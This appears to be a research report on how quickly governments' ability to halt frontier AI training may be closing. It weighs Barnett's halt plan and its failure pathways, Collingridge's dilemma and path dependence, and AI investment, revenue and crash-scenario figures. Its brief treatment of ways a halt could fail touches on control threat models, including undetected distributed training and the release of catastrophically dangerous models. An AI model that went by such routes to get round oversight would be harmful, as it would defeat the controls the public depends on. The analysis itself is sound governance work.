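# Indicators of how quickly the window for halting frontier AI is closing

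## What would it mean for the window to halt frontier AI to close?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the work of building more capable ones. To train such a model, a company uses thousands of specialized chips to process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its output. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips on which most AI runs), while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards.

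Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt the building of more capable models because they think such models could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Others share the worry but would wait until the danger is clearer. Waiting makes sense only if a halt will still be possible later. The window is the period in which governments could still impose a halt. It could close because nobody could enforce a halt any longer, or because no government would be willing to order one.

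### Three kinds of halt

How disruptive a halt would be depends on what it stops. The mildest version bans any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Companies can keep selling access to their existing models, so customers notice nothing at first. A stricter version also bans the release of new models, including finished models not yet on sale, so developers lose the return on work already done and customers lose upgrades they had planned around. The harshest version also shuts down existing services, leaving every user with the best available substitute, which may be an older program, a human or nothing at all. Used alone, "halt" means the ban on large training runs.

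Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works out that ban in detail. States would prohibit training above the threshold and gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those centers, restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and verify one another's compliance. Inference on existing models would continue, because Barnett does not regard them as catastrophically dangerous and leaving them on would reduce the scheme's material and political burden.

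Each version of a halt calls for different evidence. Investment figures matter most for a training ban, because the people who pay for new data centers are partly paying for models that do not exist yet. A ban on releases would also reduce the revenue that developers expect from their next products. Figures on adoption, use in hospitals or power grids, and military systems already in service matter only for a shutdown. Lobbying matters for all three, because AI companies have reason to fight each of them. The share of firms using AI therefore mainly measures the disruption from a shutdown, which Barnett's plan is meant to avoid.

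A training ban suffices only while existing models are safe to run. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to build a model that would, or if someone could modify it into either. Once a developer has trained such a model, governments would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters. Deleting the model would not remove that need, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips and no one knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone. Governments would then need a more demanding halt than a training ban, and the figures on everyday use would become relevant.

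### Technical and political feasibility

Barnett treats the option of restraint as preserved if major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk. This requires a halt to be both technically and politically feasible. A halt is technically feasible if governments could enforce and verify it, given where the chips, the models and the knowledge are. It is politically feasible if those in power could adopt it and keep it in force against opposition. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a government might have a register of every chip but lack the majority needed to use it.

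Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the option to halt frontier AI, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Erosion of training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
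| Catastrophically dangerous models | Their development; their release; the release of autonomous models | | |
| Risks to political feasibility | | Societal dependence and public support; geopolitical changes | AI company influence; refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Algorithmic progress means that developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing. Barnett cites estimates of a three-fold to sixty-fold reduction each year. Even at the slow end, a model that takes 10,000 GPUs today would take about 370 in three years, so a threshold that covers it today would no longer cover it. Distributed training spreads one run over many small sites, none of which looks suspicious. Inference scaling adds capability without a new training run by letting a finished model work longer on a problem.

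All five pathways in the "almost impossible" column are technical, and three of the four reversible ones are political. If the ratings are right, figures on money, use and lobbying measure the part of the window that a change of government or public mood could reopen. On states that refuse inspection, Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

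The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though, and two of them are in tension. Barnett rates societal dependence as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible, yet also marks each as worsening the effects of the other. A company whose influence comes only from money may lose it at the next election. But "reversible" looks optimistic when the influence comes from millions of customers who would miss the company's product, because it will last about as long as they depend on the product.

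### The dependence argument

The argument that the window could close for political reasons has four steps. People, firms and governments use AI more and more. This increases what they would lose if it were withdrawn. Those with the most to lose organize to prevent that. Politicians, faced with organized opposition and visible losses, leave the industry alone.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) applies this reasoning to the point when AI can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. Such AI would be so valuable that the temptation to continue would be intense, and industry lobbyists would strongly resist a pause. AI good enough to speed up safety research would also speed up capabilities research, probably by more. A clandestine project that once needed a team of PhDs could need only one person in a garage, which would make it harder to catch.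 A plan made now may also not fit a society that AI has since transformed.

Some advocates of a moratorium on AI chips say that a halt in 2023 would have cost venture capitalists tens of billions of dollars. They argue that AI-heavy companies now make up so much of the stock market that ordinary savers would also lose money, through their pensions and index funds. A reader who replied to Dickens raised the related question of how an AI company's stock market listing would affect the difficulty of pausing.

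Each step is plausible, but none is guaranteed. Heavy use makes AI hard to give up only where the substitutes are poor. A firm that could return to last year's software within a week does not depend on AI, however heavily it uses it. A training ban would leave existing AI in use. The losses would be forgone improvements and lower returns than investors hoped for, and they would fall first on developers, chip suppliers and shareholders. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a shutdown. For a training ban, it has to rest on investment and expectations, and use alone matters much less.

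Dickens wrote in support of Katja Grace's short case for pausing as soon as possible, which responds to people who favor pausing later. They hope that more advanced models will help with safety research during the pause, and they fear that an early pause would use up the public's limited patience or provoke a backlash if no danger appeared. Grace replies that governments cannot stop an industry immediately, so development would continue rapidly while they prepared. She also argues that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, so waiting for certainty would mean acting late. In her view, a first pause would make a second one easier because the systems for pausing would already exist and fewer people would believe that pausing is impossible.

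This last claim matters most here because it implies that governments can widen the window by pausing. It is also the least certain. If voters came to see a first pause as costly and needless, its opponents would have an argument against a second. An early pause may also not be possible. Dickens concedes that by the time the political support and the legal framework exist, "as soon as possible" may already have turned into "at human level".

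Dickens also offers a reason why the window might widen even without a pause. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts to take people's jobs, the resulting anger may outweigh the economic incentive to continue. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects both forces at once. One bloc would consist of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, including its own staff, service firms and infrastructure providers. The opposing bloc would consist of people who know AI mainly through lost work or lost autonomy. Many of them would be skilled professionals, and so perhaps better placed to organize than the displaced workers of earlier periods. Neither Dickens nor Jedlička has data to show which bloc would grow faster. Until someone does, a rise in adoption could indicate growing support for the industry or growing opposition to it.

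### Collingridge's dilemma

The fear of acting too late is older than AI, and the British scholar David Collingridge gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could change its course but does not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 its design or use would have been easy to change, but no one could foresee the air pollution. Now that everyone knows about the pollution, change is hard. Collingridge called this process entrenchment. Other technologies grow up around the first, so changing it means changing many others.

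Collingridge partly developed indicators of his own. Genus and Stirling list the traits he associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, capital intensity and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. AI data centers plainly share the last two traits, so there is a stronger theoretical case for using capital spending as an indicator than for using a survey of chatbot users. But the case is weaker for a training ban than for a shutdown, because a data center built for training can be used for inference instead.

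He also described how electricity planners built generously in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then seemed to prove the planners right. He called this the hedging circle. If the same thing happens with data centers, a building boom will cause some of the rise in use that follows it, so treating the two as separate signs of dependence would be double counting.

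Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes society can easily discover and correct. Croy objects that this choice requires estimating how difficult correction will be, and Collingridge's own premise is that nobody can make such forecasts early on. Croy argues that knowledge arrives gradually, and that most technologies spend years in a middle state in which people can predict some consequences tolerably well. If AI is in that state now, imperfect indicators may still be worth having.

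Since 1980, regulators have done better than the dilemma in its bleakest form would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that interests gather around a technology and obstruct control, but argues that regulators in industrial democracies have often caught up anyway. For example, they let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. The article counts catching up as success only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime. It also places diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest cases, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well. The car precedent shows that governments can change an entrenched technology, which is a smaller feat than stopping its development.

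### Path dependence

Economists explain entrenchment by increasing returns, meaning that the more people adopt something, the more the next person gains by adopting it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may choose either side of the road. At first, some drive on the left and others on the right. Once one side gets ahead by chance, it becomes the sensible choice for everyone, and a small inducement won't get anyone to switch.

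A numerical version, which Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts from Arthur, shows where the lock closes. Suppose two techniques, A and B, compete, and each gains 0.1 in value for every earlier adopter. Half of the newcomers have a natural taste for B: they value B at 10 and A at 8 before anyone has adopted either. With *a* earlier adopters of A and *b* of B, such a person picks A when

8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, that is, when *a* − *b* > 20.

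Until A's lead passes 20, it changes at random, depending on who arrives next. After that, even those who prefer B choose A, so the lead only grows and the market is locked in. The winner is not guaranteed to be the better technique in the long run.

This threshold is exact because Arthur assumed the payoffs, and nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI. The model also describes people choosing one at a time between rival techniques, whereas a halt is a state's decision about a whole field. Arthur found that marginal policies, such as a modest tax or subsidy, may fail to overcome lock-in, but a legal prohibition is not marginal. Puffert also reports an objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who hold that people with foresight and the means to coordinate will usually avoid or repair a bad lock-in if the repair is worthwhile.

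Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that such repair is much harder in politics. Leaving a path becomes harder as people build skills, organizations and expectations around existing rules. Politicians have short time horizons, there are no prices to reveal mistakes, and constitutions make the status quo difficult to change. Groups that gain some power can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favor, so a small early advantage may grow. The last two steps of the dependence argument rely on this mechanism. The same mechanism would also protect a halt already in law, with its own inspectors and budget and a treaty behind it, which gives some support to Grace's view that the first pause is the hardest.

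### What a good indicator needs

In these theories, the quantity of interest is the cost of changing course. No statistical office publishes it, so an indicator has to stand in for it. The data should be public so that people who disagree about AI can check the same number. If only an AI company can see a figure, the company could release it selectively, and it has a stake in the answer. The data should also come out regularly and by an unchanged method, because a single survey cannot show change over time and so cannot test the claim that the window is closing.

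The hardest requirement is a stated link between the number and the losses a halt would cause. Anyone offering the number should specify which kind of halt they mean, who would bear the loss, and what those people would use instead. A count of weekly chatbot users could meet the first two requirements but fail this one, because it doesn't show how many of those users would be worse off a month after losing the service. Even a number with a sound link can more easily show whether the window is closing than when it will close, and Barnett doubts that any reliable indicator comes before a point of no return.

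## How large are AI investment and revenue relative to the economy?

Listed companies report investment and revenue every quarter, and government statisticians publish spending on construction and equipment, so the data are public and regular, as a good indicator's should be. The figures bear on a halt indirectly, by showing how much money companies, lenders and suppliers have tied to the growth of AI, and so how strong a reason they have to resist one. They do not measure the loss from a halt, because data centers could switch to inference under a training ban and customers could switch to substitutes in a shutdown.

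Economists usually judge whether a sum is large by dividing it by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. US GDP is now about $33 trillion, so 1% of it is about $330 billion.

### Capital spending

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI means mainly data centers, chips and power supply. Published estimates of AI capex in the United States range from 1.3% to about 3% of GDP, mostly because economists differ in what they count.

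The quickest way to estimate AI investment is to add up the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculates that hyperscaler capex rose from 0.3% of US GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and that analysts' forecasts imply roughly 3% a year from 2027 to 2029.

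That fraction divides hyperscalers' worldwide capex by US GDP alone. Some of that capex also has little to do with AI. For example, only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud division. The total also leaves out spending by all other companies.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to correct all of this. The bank's economists start with a consensus forecast of $794 billion for the hyperscalers in 2026. They subtract the hyperscalers' 2022 spending because they attribute nearly all the growth since then to AI. They add AI spending by other American companies, listed and private, and by companies abroad. Where possible, they exclude leased equipment that another company has already counted as its own purchase. The total is $1 trillion worldwide. They estimate from the locations of announced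 projects that $581 billion of it will be spent in the United States, or 1.8% of US GDP. The unadjusted $794 billion would be about 2.5%. The economists admit that some of their assumptions are hard to verify, but two cross-checks, one based on company profits and one on government and trade data, give similar totals.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses official statistics to estimate that the US spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. Businesses were already buying computers before the AI boom, so Furman also estimates how far this spending exceeds its 2015–2022 trend. The excess was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that imports supply three-quarters of the extra equipment and construction, so the extra spending adds much less than that to GDP.

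*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines the two approaches. It counts only the spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, but all spending on data center construction. For network switches, Epoch avoids the official series on communications equipment, which also includes ordinary telecom gear, and uses the sales of Arista, which has 19% of the world market for data center Ethernet switches. Those sales imply a world market of about $36 billion a year, and Epoch assigns 70% of it to the United States. This estimate looks shaky, but it hardly affects the total, since 70% of $36 billion is less than 0.1% of GDP. The trend for computers matters much more, because if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI servers, the above-trend figure understates AI spending.

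| Estimate | What it counts | Where | Baseline | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slok | All hyperscaler capex | Worldwide | None (gross) | 1.4% in 2025; about 3% forecast for 2027–2029 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related capex of many companies | US | Above 2022 level for most companies | 1.8% in 2026 |
| Furman, gross | Data centers, computers, communications equipment | US | None (gross) | 2.5% in 2026 |
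| Furman, above trend | The same | US | Above 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% in third quarter of 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Computers, data center construction and networking | US | Above 2015–2022 trend for computers only | Doubled during the boom |

The estimate changes again when more kinds of spending are counted. Panday and Gruenwald, at the rating agency S&P Global, include power construction, software and research, and measure this spending against a trend that starts in 2011.

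Fitzgerald's quarterly figure of $210 billion, multiplied by four, equals Furman's annual total of $840 billion, but this is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either number. Fitzgerald counts four companies' worldwide spending, including Amazon's warehouses, while Furman counts spending by all businesses inside the United States, including office computers that have nothing to do with AI.

Domestic spending above trend is the better guide to how much investment in the United States exists because of AI. The worldwide company total is better for judging how hard the companies would fight a halt, because a hyperscaler has as much reason to protect a data center in Europe as one in Ohio. None of these series separates training capacity from inference capacity, so they don't show how much of the 1.3% or the 3% a training ban would threaten.

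### Revenue

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. To compare that with GDP, one first turns it into a yearly rate:

$17 billion × 4 = $68 billion a year

$68 billion ÷ $33 trillion ≈ 0.2% of US GDP

The multiplication assumes sales stay level for a year, which would be a sharp change from Anthropic's recent growth. Its revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. However, its quarterly growth has slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

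OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is now the smaller of the two by revenue. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its yearly rate at the end of November at about $50 billion, unchanged from two months before. Together the two companies earn about $118 billion a year, a little under 0.4% of US GDP. The whole sector earns more, because Google, Microsoft and Meta also make money from AI, but mostly within larger cloud, software and advertising businesses, where outsiders cannot easily separate it. If all other developers together earned as much from their models as these two, which is only a guess, the total would be about 0.7% of GDP.

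Even these small percentages overstate the industry's relative size, because they divide both companies' worldwide sales by US GDP. Goldman Sachs equates $1 trillion with 0.9% of world GDP, which makes $118 billion only about 0.1%. Dividing by US GDP is still a useful way to convey size, but the result is not the share of American output that comes from AI.

AI revenue divided by US GDP would not be AI's share of output even if every customer were American. GDP counts value added, which is a company's sales minus the goods and services it buys from other companies and uses up, while revenue includes those purchases. Suppose a law firm pays an AI developer $100, the developer pays a cloud company $60 of that for computing, and the cloud company spends $40 of the $60 on chips. The three suppliers report $200 in total revenue, although the law firm spent only $100. An estimate of "AI revenue"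 that adds developers, cloud companies and chipmakers together therefore counts some of the money two or three times. Adding hyperscaler capex to chipmakers' sales also double-counts, because much of the capex is spent on those chips.

Revenue also depends on prices. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A price cut that brings in new users can make customers more dependent on a model without increasing the company's revenue.

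The gap between revenue and investment is more informative than either figure alone. The two leading developers earn about $118 billion a year, while companies worldwide are investing about $1 trillion in AI. The comparison is rough, since data centers last for years and also serve other customers. Still, most of the money at stake depends on future sales, so investors could fiercely resist even a training ban.

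### Contracted spending

Contracts show what companies have promised to pay in the future, which the last quarter's capex and revenue do not capture. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected computing payments.

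Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments equals 2.7% of annual US GDP, but the payments are spread over many years. If they were spread evenly over, say, ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, or roughly 0.3% of GDP. That is still more than the company's current revenue, and it doesn't include salaries. Anthropic can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing or keeps finding investors who believe it will. A ban on training better models would put that growth in doubt without reducing what Anthropic owes.

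The hyperscalers have promised more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports a Bloomberg tally of $1.3 trillion in future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders across Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Some of this money is not for data centers, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for content. Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to the total would also count some spending twice, because when Anthropic agrees to rent capacity from a cloud company and that company orders chips to supply it, both commitments pay for the same chips.

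Sources differ on how binding these promises are. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) treats the leases as spending already locked in. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, reports that the companies could in theory renegotiate and that it is unclear when, or whether, they will spend the money. Some contracts can be cancelled at short notice. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Payments from December 2026 onward would total $37.5 billion, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is firm. Markus Academy's *Data Centers* puts the cost of all planned US capacity at $8.2 trillion over about a decade, but a developer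 can shelve a plan without breaking any contract.

The totals can also grow faster than the underlying activity. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion by the summer of 2026, on Morgan Stanley's count, and Fitzgerald gives $924 billion for the end of September. Use of AI did not grow that fast. Anthropic is replacing short-term computing deals with multi-year ones, and says that computing costs it significantly more under the short-term deals. A company that makes this switch reports higher commitments even if it uses no more computing than before. The rise is therefore poor evidence of demand, but it is still evidence of entrenchment, because the company is committed for longer.

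Commitments matter politically because other people borrow against them, and each new lender has a reason to oppose a halt. Morgan Stanley's analysts explain that a data center developer can borrow the money to build against a hyperscaler's signed lease, before the hyperscaler has paid anything. The hyperscalers also have less cash of their own. Over the past twelve months, the four that Fitzgerald follows had $62 billion left after capex, 70% less than a year earlier. Columbia Business School describes a growing reliance on private credit firms and real estate investors.

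Much of this interest would fade if the companies stopped replacing their equipment. Alphabet says that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If a government let companies use up their existing chips but limited new orders, their stake in hardware would therefore shrink, though the 30-year leases would remain.

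### Earlier booms

AI investment is already large by historical standards. Slok puts the peak of the telecom and fiber boom at 1.2% of US GDP in 2000 and the peak of the housing boom at 6.6% in 2005. Hyperscaler capex at 3% would be more than twice the telecom peak and less than half the housing peak. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to average about 2.8% of GDP over the whole buildout, more than railroad investment reached at its peak. Goldman Sachs, however, estimates that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, so its own forecast of 2.8% for AI in 2028 is within the usual range.

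These comparisons have all the problems of the modern figures. Slok's 3% includes data centers abroad. Furman's 1.3% is an above-trend figure, while the almost identical figure for the telecom peak is gross. Telecom's share of GDP rose by only 0.4 percentage points during its boom, so AI's rise is about three times as large. The economics blog Noahpinion points out that one chart of past booms mistakenly used telecom spending from 2020 instead of 2000, when it was $120 billion.

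All of these booms ended despite their size. Railroad building slumped after the financial panic of 1873. Telecom investment collapsed after 2000 and helped bring on a mild recession. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and the accompanying recession was severe. That drop of 3.2 percentage points is about as large as all the hyperscaler capex analysts expect in 2027. A high share of GDP therefore doesn't by itself show that an activity has become impossible to stop.

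A bust can happen more easily than a halt, however, because thousands of investors and lenders each decide to stop spending and no legislature has to vote for the losses. A government that ordered a halt would have to choose those losses and answer for them at the next election. An AI bust could also make a halt politically easier or harder. Less money would be at stake and fewer people would expect to profit, but a government already facing a recession might not want to risk making it worse.

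## How much would the economy lose if frontier AI were halted?

Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that the data center buildout had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year. This is much less than some earlier figures suggest. Fortune (2025), for example, reported Furman's calculation that investment in computers, software and related equipment accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Such figures make it seem that the economy would barely have grown without AI and that a halt would be close to unaffordable.

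The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 92% figure is the growth of one category of spending divided by the growth of GDP. That category made up only 4% of GDP, but it was growing fast while the rest of the economy was almost flat. The category also includes ordinary office computers and software. The figure doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Furman pointed out at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other sectors would have grown more.

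### What the buildout adds to GDP

The largest correction is for imports. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up spending and then subtracting imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $100 server and $90 of it comes from abroad, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $90, and GDP rises by only $10. Furman assumes that imports supply close to 90% of the computers and 80% of the communications equipment, but only about 10% of the construction. This spending exceeds its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that goes to imported equipment, so only the remaining 0.3% adds to GDP.

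The Fed's model, a set of 284 equations that its staff have used since 1996, also estimates the indirect effects. Builders and suppliers spend what they earn, but the Fed responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment. On balance, the buildout has lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.3 points including the share gains.

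Furman's model treats rises and falls almost symmetrically, so he can also use it to estimate the effect of a bust. If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, which is far short of a recession. The potential loss grows over time, though. If spending levels off at the 1.6% of GDP it should reach by the end of 2026, the buildout alone will have raised GDP by about 0.45% at the end of 2028. If spending keeps climbing by half a percent of GDP each year, the figure will be 0.7%, more than twice today's.

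Other economists get results of the same order. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, who attributes 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors. Allen's estimate is larger than Furman's 0.3% because it is a contribution to one year's growth, while Furman's is the whole effect since mid-2024. Panday and Gruenwald found that GDP was about half a percentage point larger in mid-2025 than it would have been on the earlier trend. *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (UH News, 2026) reports that economists at the University of Hawaiʻi also expect slower growth without AI but no recession.

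The loss depends largely on whether other investment would replace AI spending. Outside data centers and the equipment in them, private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction is down 22% in a year. If AI has pushed up interest rates and electricity prices, a halt would ease those costs for other projects. But Allen calls the fall in other equipment spending "worryingly broad-based", which suggests weak demand. If so, a halt would remove one of the few things still growing.

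The research firm Capital Economics has looked at a gradual slowdown in AI investment. Its adviser Vicky Redwood argues that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify planned spending, so investment will probably grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028 (Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). Redwood estimates that the slowdown would take 0.3 percentage points off US growth and that the 10% fall might take 0.1% off GDP.

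Redwood's colleague Stephen Brown adds that data centers take so long to build that work already under way would continue, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Brown's forecast assumes that demand for AI services stays firm, which could hold under a training ban but would not under a shutdown.

Imports soften the effect of an AI slowdown on American GDP because part of the loss falls on the countries that export to the US. Redwood expects a slowdown in AI investment to lower growth next year by about 3 percentage points in Taiwan and 1 point in South Korea. This matters for Barnett's plan, which relies on tracking chip production, because the places that make the chips would lose the most relative to the size of their economies.

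### Share prices and debt

A fall in share prices could do more damage than a fall in construction. People who own shares spend part of any gain and cut back after a loss, which economists call the wealth effect. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, works through the arithmetic for a 30% fall in the US market:

$24 trillion of lost wealth × 3 cents per dollar = $720 billion less spending a year

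Baker estimates that a stock market crash would cut spending by a little over 2% of GDP, and expects this to cause a recession when combined with a collapse in AI investment. Furman replies that the wealth effect since the pandemic has looked more like 1 cent of spending per dollar of wealth, two cents below Baker's figure. The same crash would then cut spending by $240 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, which would mean a slowdown rather than a probable recession.

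Furman's evidence is that consumption is not an unusually large share of GDP, even after five years of enormous stock gains. Baker suggests that people have spent some of those gains on homes, which the national accounts record as investment. Other estimates support the larger effect. In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn cites a Banque de France study that puts the effect at 2.7 cents and attributes about half of the growth in US consumption in 2025 to stock prices. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), by the Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach, finds that the effect has strengthened over time.

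The economy is heavily exposed to a halt because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. *The rising risk of the AI-versus-everything-else economy* (Phillips, 2026) puts technology companies at about 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and closer to 50% with Amazon and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists the wealth Americans hold in these shares among the main obstacles to slowing AI.

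Several forecasters have modeled a crash. Bloomberg Economics came closest to modeling a halt, because its scenario includes a pause in data center construction. According to 凤凰网's *AI泡沫若破裂代价多大？* (2026), a Chinese account of the scenario, share prices fall by 20%, lenders charge companies more, and US growth in 2027 drops from about 2% to 0.5%, with two quarters of contraction. The rating agency Fitch assumes a 35% fall in share prices, which would shrink US GDP by 0.6% in 2027, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*. *The Economist*, in an article reprinted by The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* a global recession, calculates the effect of a crash like the one after 2000.

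| Estimate | Assumed shock | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | Buildout ends, AI share gains disappear | Growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
| Redwood, in Ma | AI investment slows, then falls 10%; S&P 500 ends 2027 17% below its peak | 0.3 points off growth from investment; a drag of about 0.4% of GDP from shares |
| Bloomberg, in 凤凰网 | Shares fall 20%, data center construction pauses, credit tightens | Growth 1.5 points lower |
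| Fitch, in Investment Executive | Shares fall 35% in six months | GDP falls 0.6% in 2027 |
| *The Economist*, in The Nightly | Shares fall as after 2000 | Consumer spending down by 1.6% of GDP |
| Baker | Shares fall 30% | Consumer spending down by just over 2% of GDP |

The estimates differ mainly in how far they assume share prices fall, which economists have no good way of predicting. Krugman (2026), in *After the Bubble Bursts*, relies on history instead and expects a burst AI bubble to "almost surely cause a recession", with unemployment staying high for years. Redwood argues from the same history that recessions have sometimes followed investment booms, but that a fall in capital spending has rarely been enough to cause one by itself.

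Debt could make a crash worse, because a company that misses its payments passes its losses on to lenders. The hyperscalers now rely more on borrowing and leases, and Van Nieuwerburgh warns that some of these arrangements make it hard to see who would bear a loss. Phillips reports that AI-related borrowers accounted for more than half of net investment-grade bond issuance in the first eight months of 2026. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, 87% of market contacts named AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026).

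Finance professors disagree about how far the damage would spread. In October the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of experts about the risks of so much investment in AI, and Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) printed some of the answers. Loretta Mester saw a risk to the wider economy, citing the hyperscalers' growing debts and suppliers that fund their own customers. John Cochrane worried more about wars and financial crises, which hit many industries at once.

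Darrell Duffie thought that the system becomes more fragile when chip suppliers fund their customers. Jonathan Parker thought that this funding keeps losses inside the sector and away from banks and pension funds. Parker's point matters for a halt because bank failures made the 2008 crisis so severe. Bloomberg's scenario has more defaults but no collapse of the financial system.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

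A fall in US share prices in the autumn provided a small test of these forecasts. Prices peaked in early October. By November 8 the hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27%, by Krugman's account, and the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had risen sharply. In mid-November the S&P 500 was about 5% below its high, and the Nasdaq, which holds more technology companies, was 11% below, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026). Prices then recovered somewhat, and the S&P 500 lost 3.1% over the whole of November, according to Yardeni's *Tug-of-War* (2026).

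凤凰网 links the sharp fall in prices in early November to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which made investors worry that data center construction would slow. A scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive also hurt prices, so nobody can say how much the election contributed. But if the election caused much of the fall, investors would start to lose money while a legislature was still debating a halt, and their losses would become an argument in the debate.

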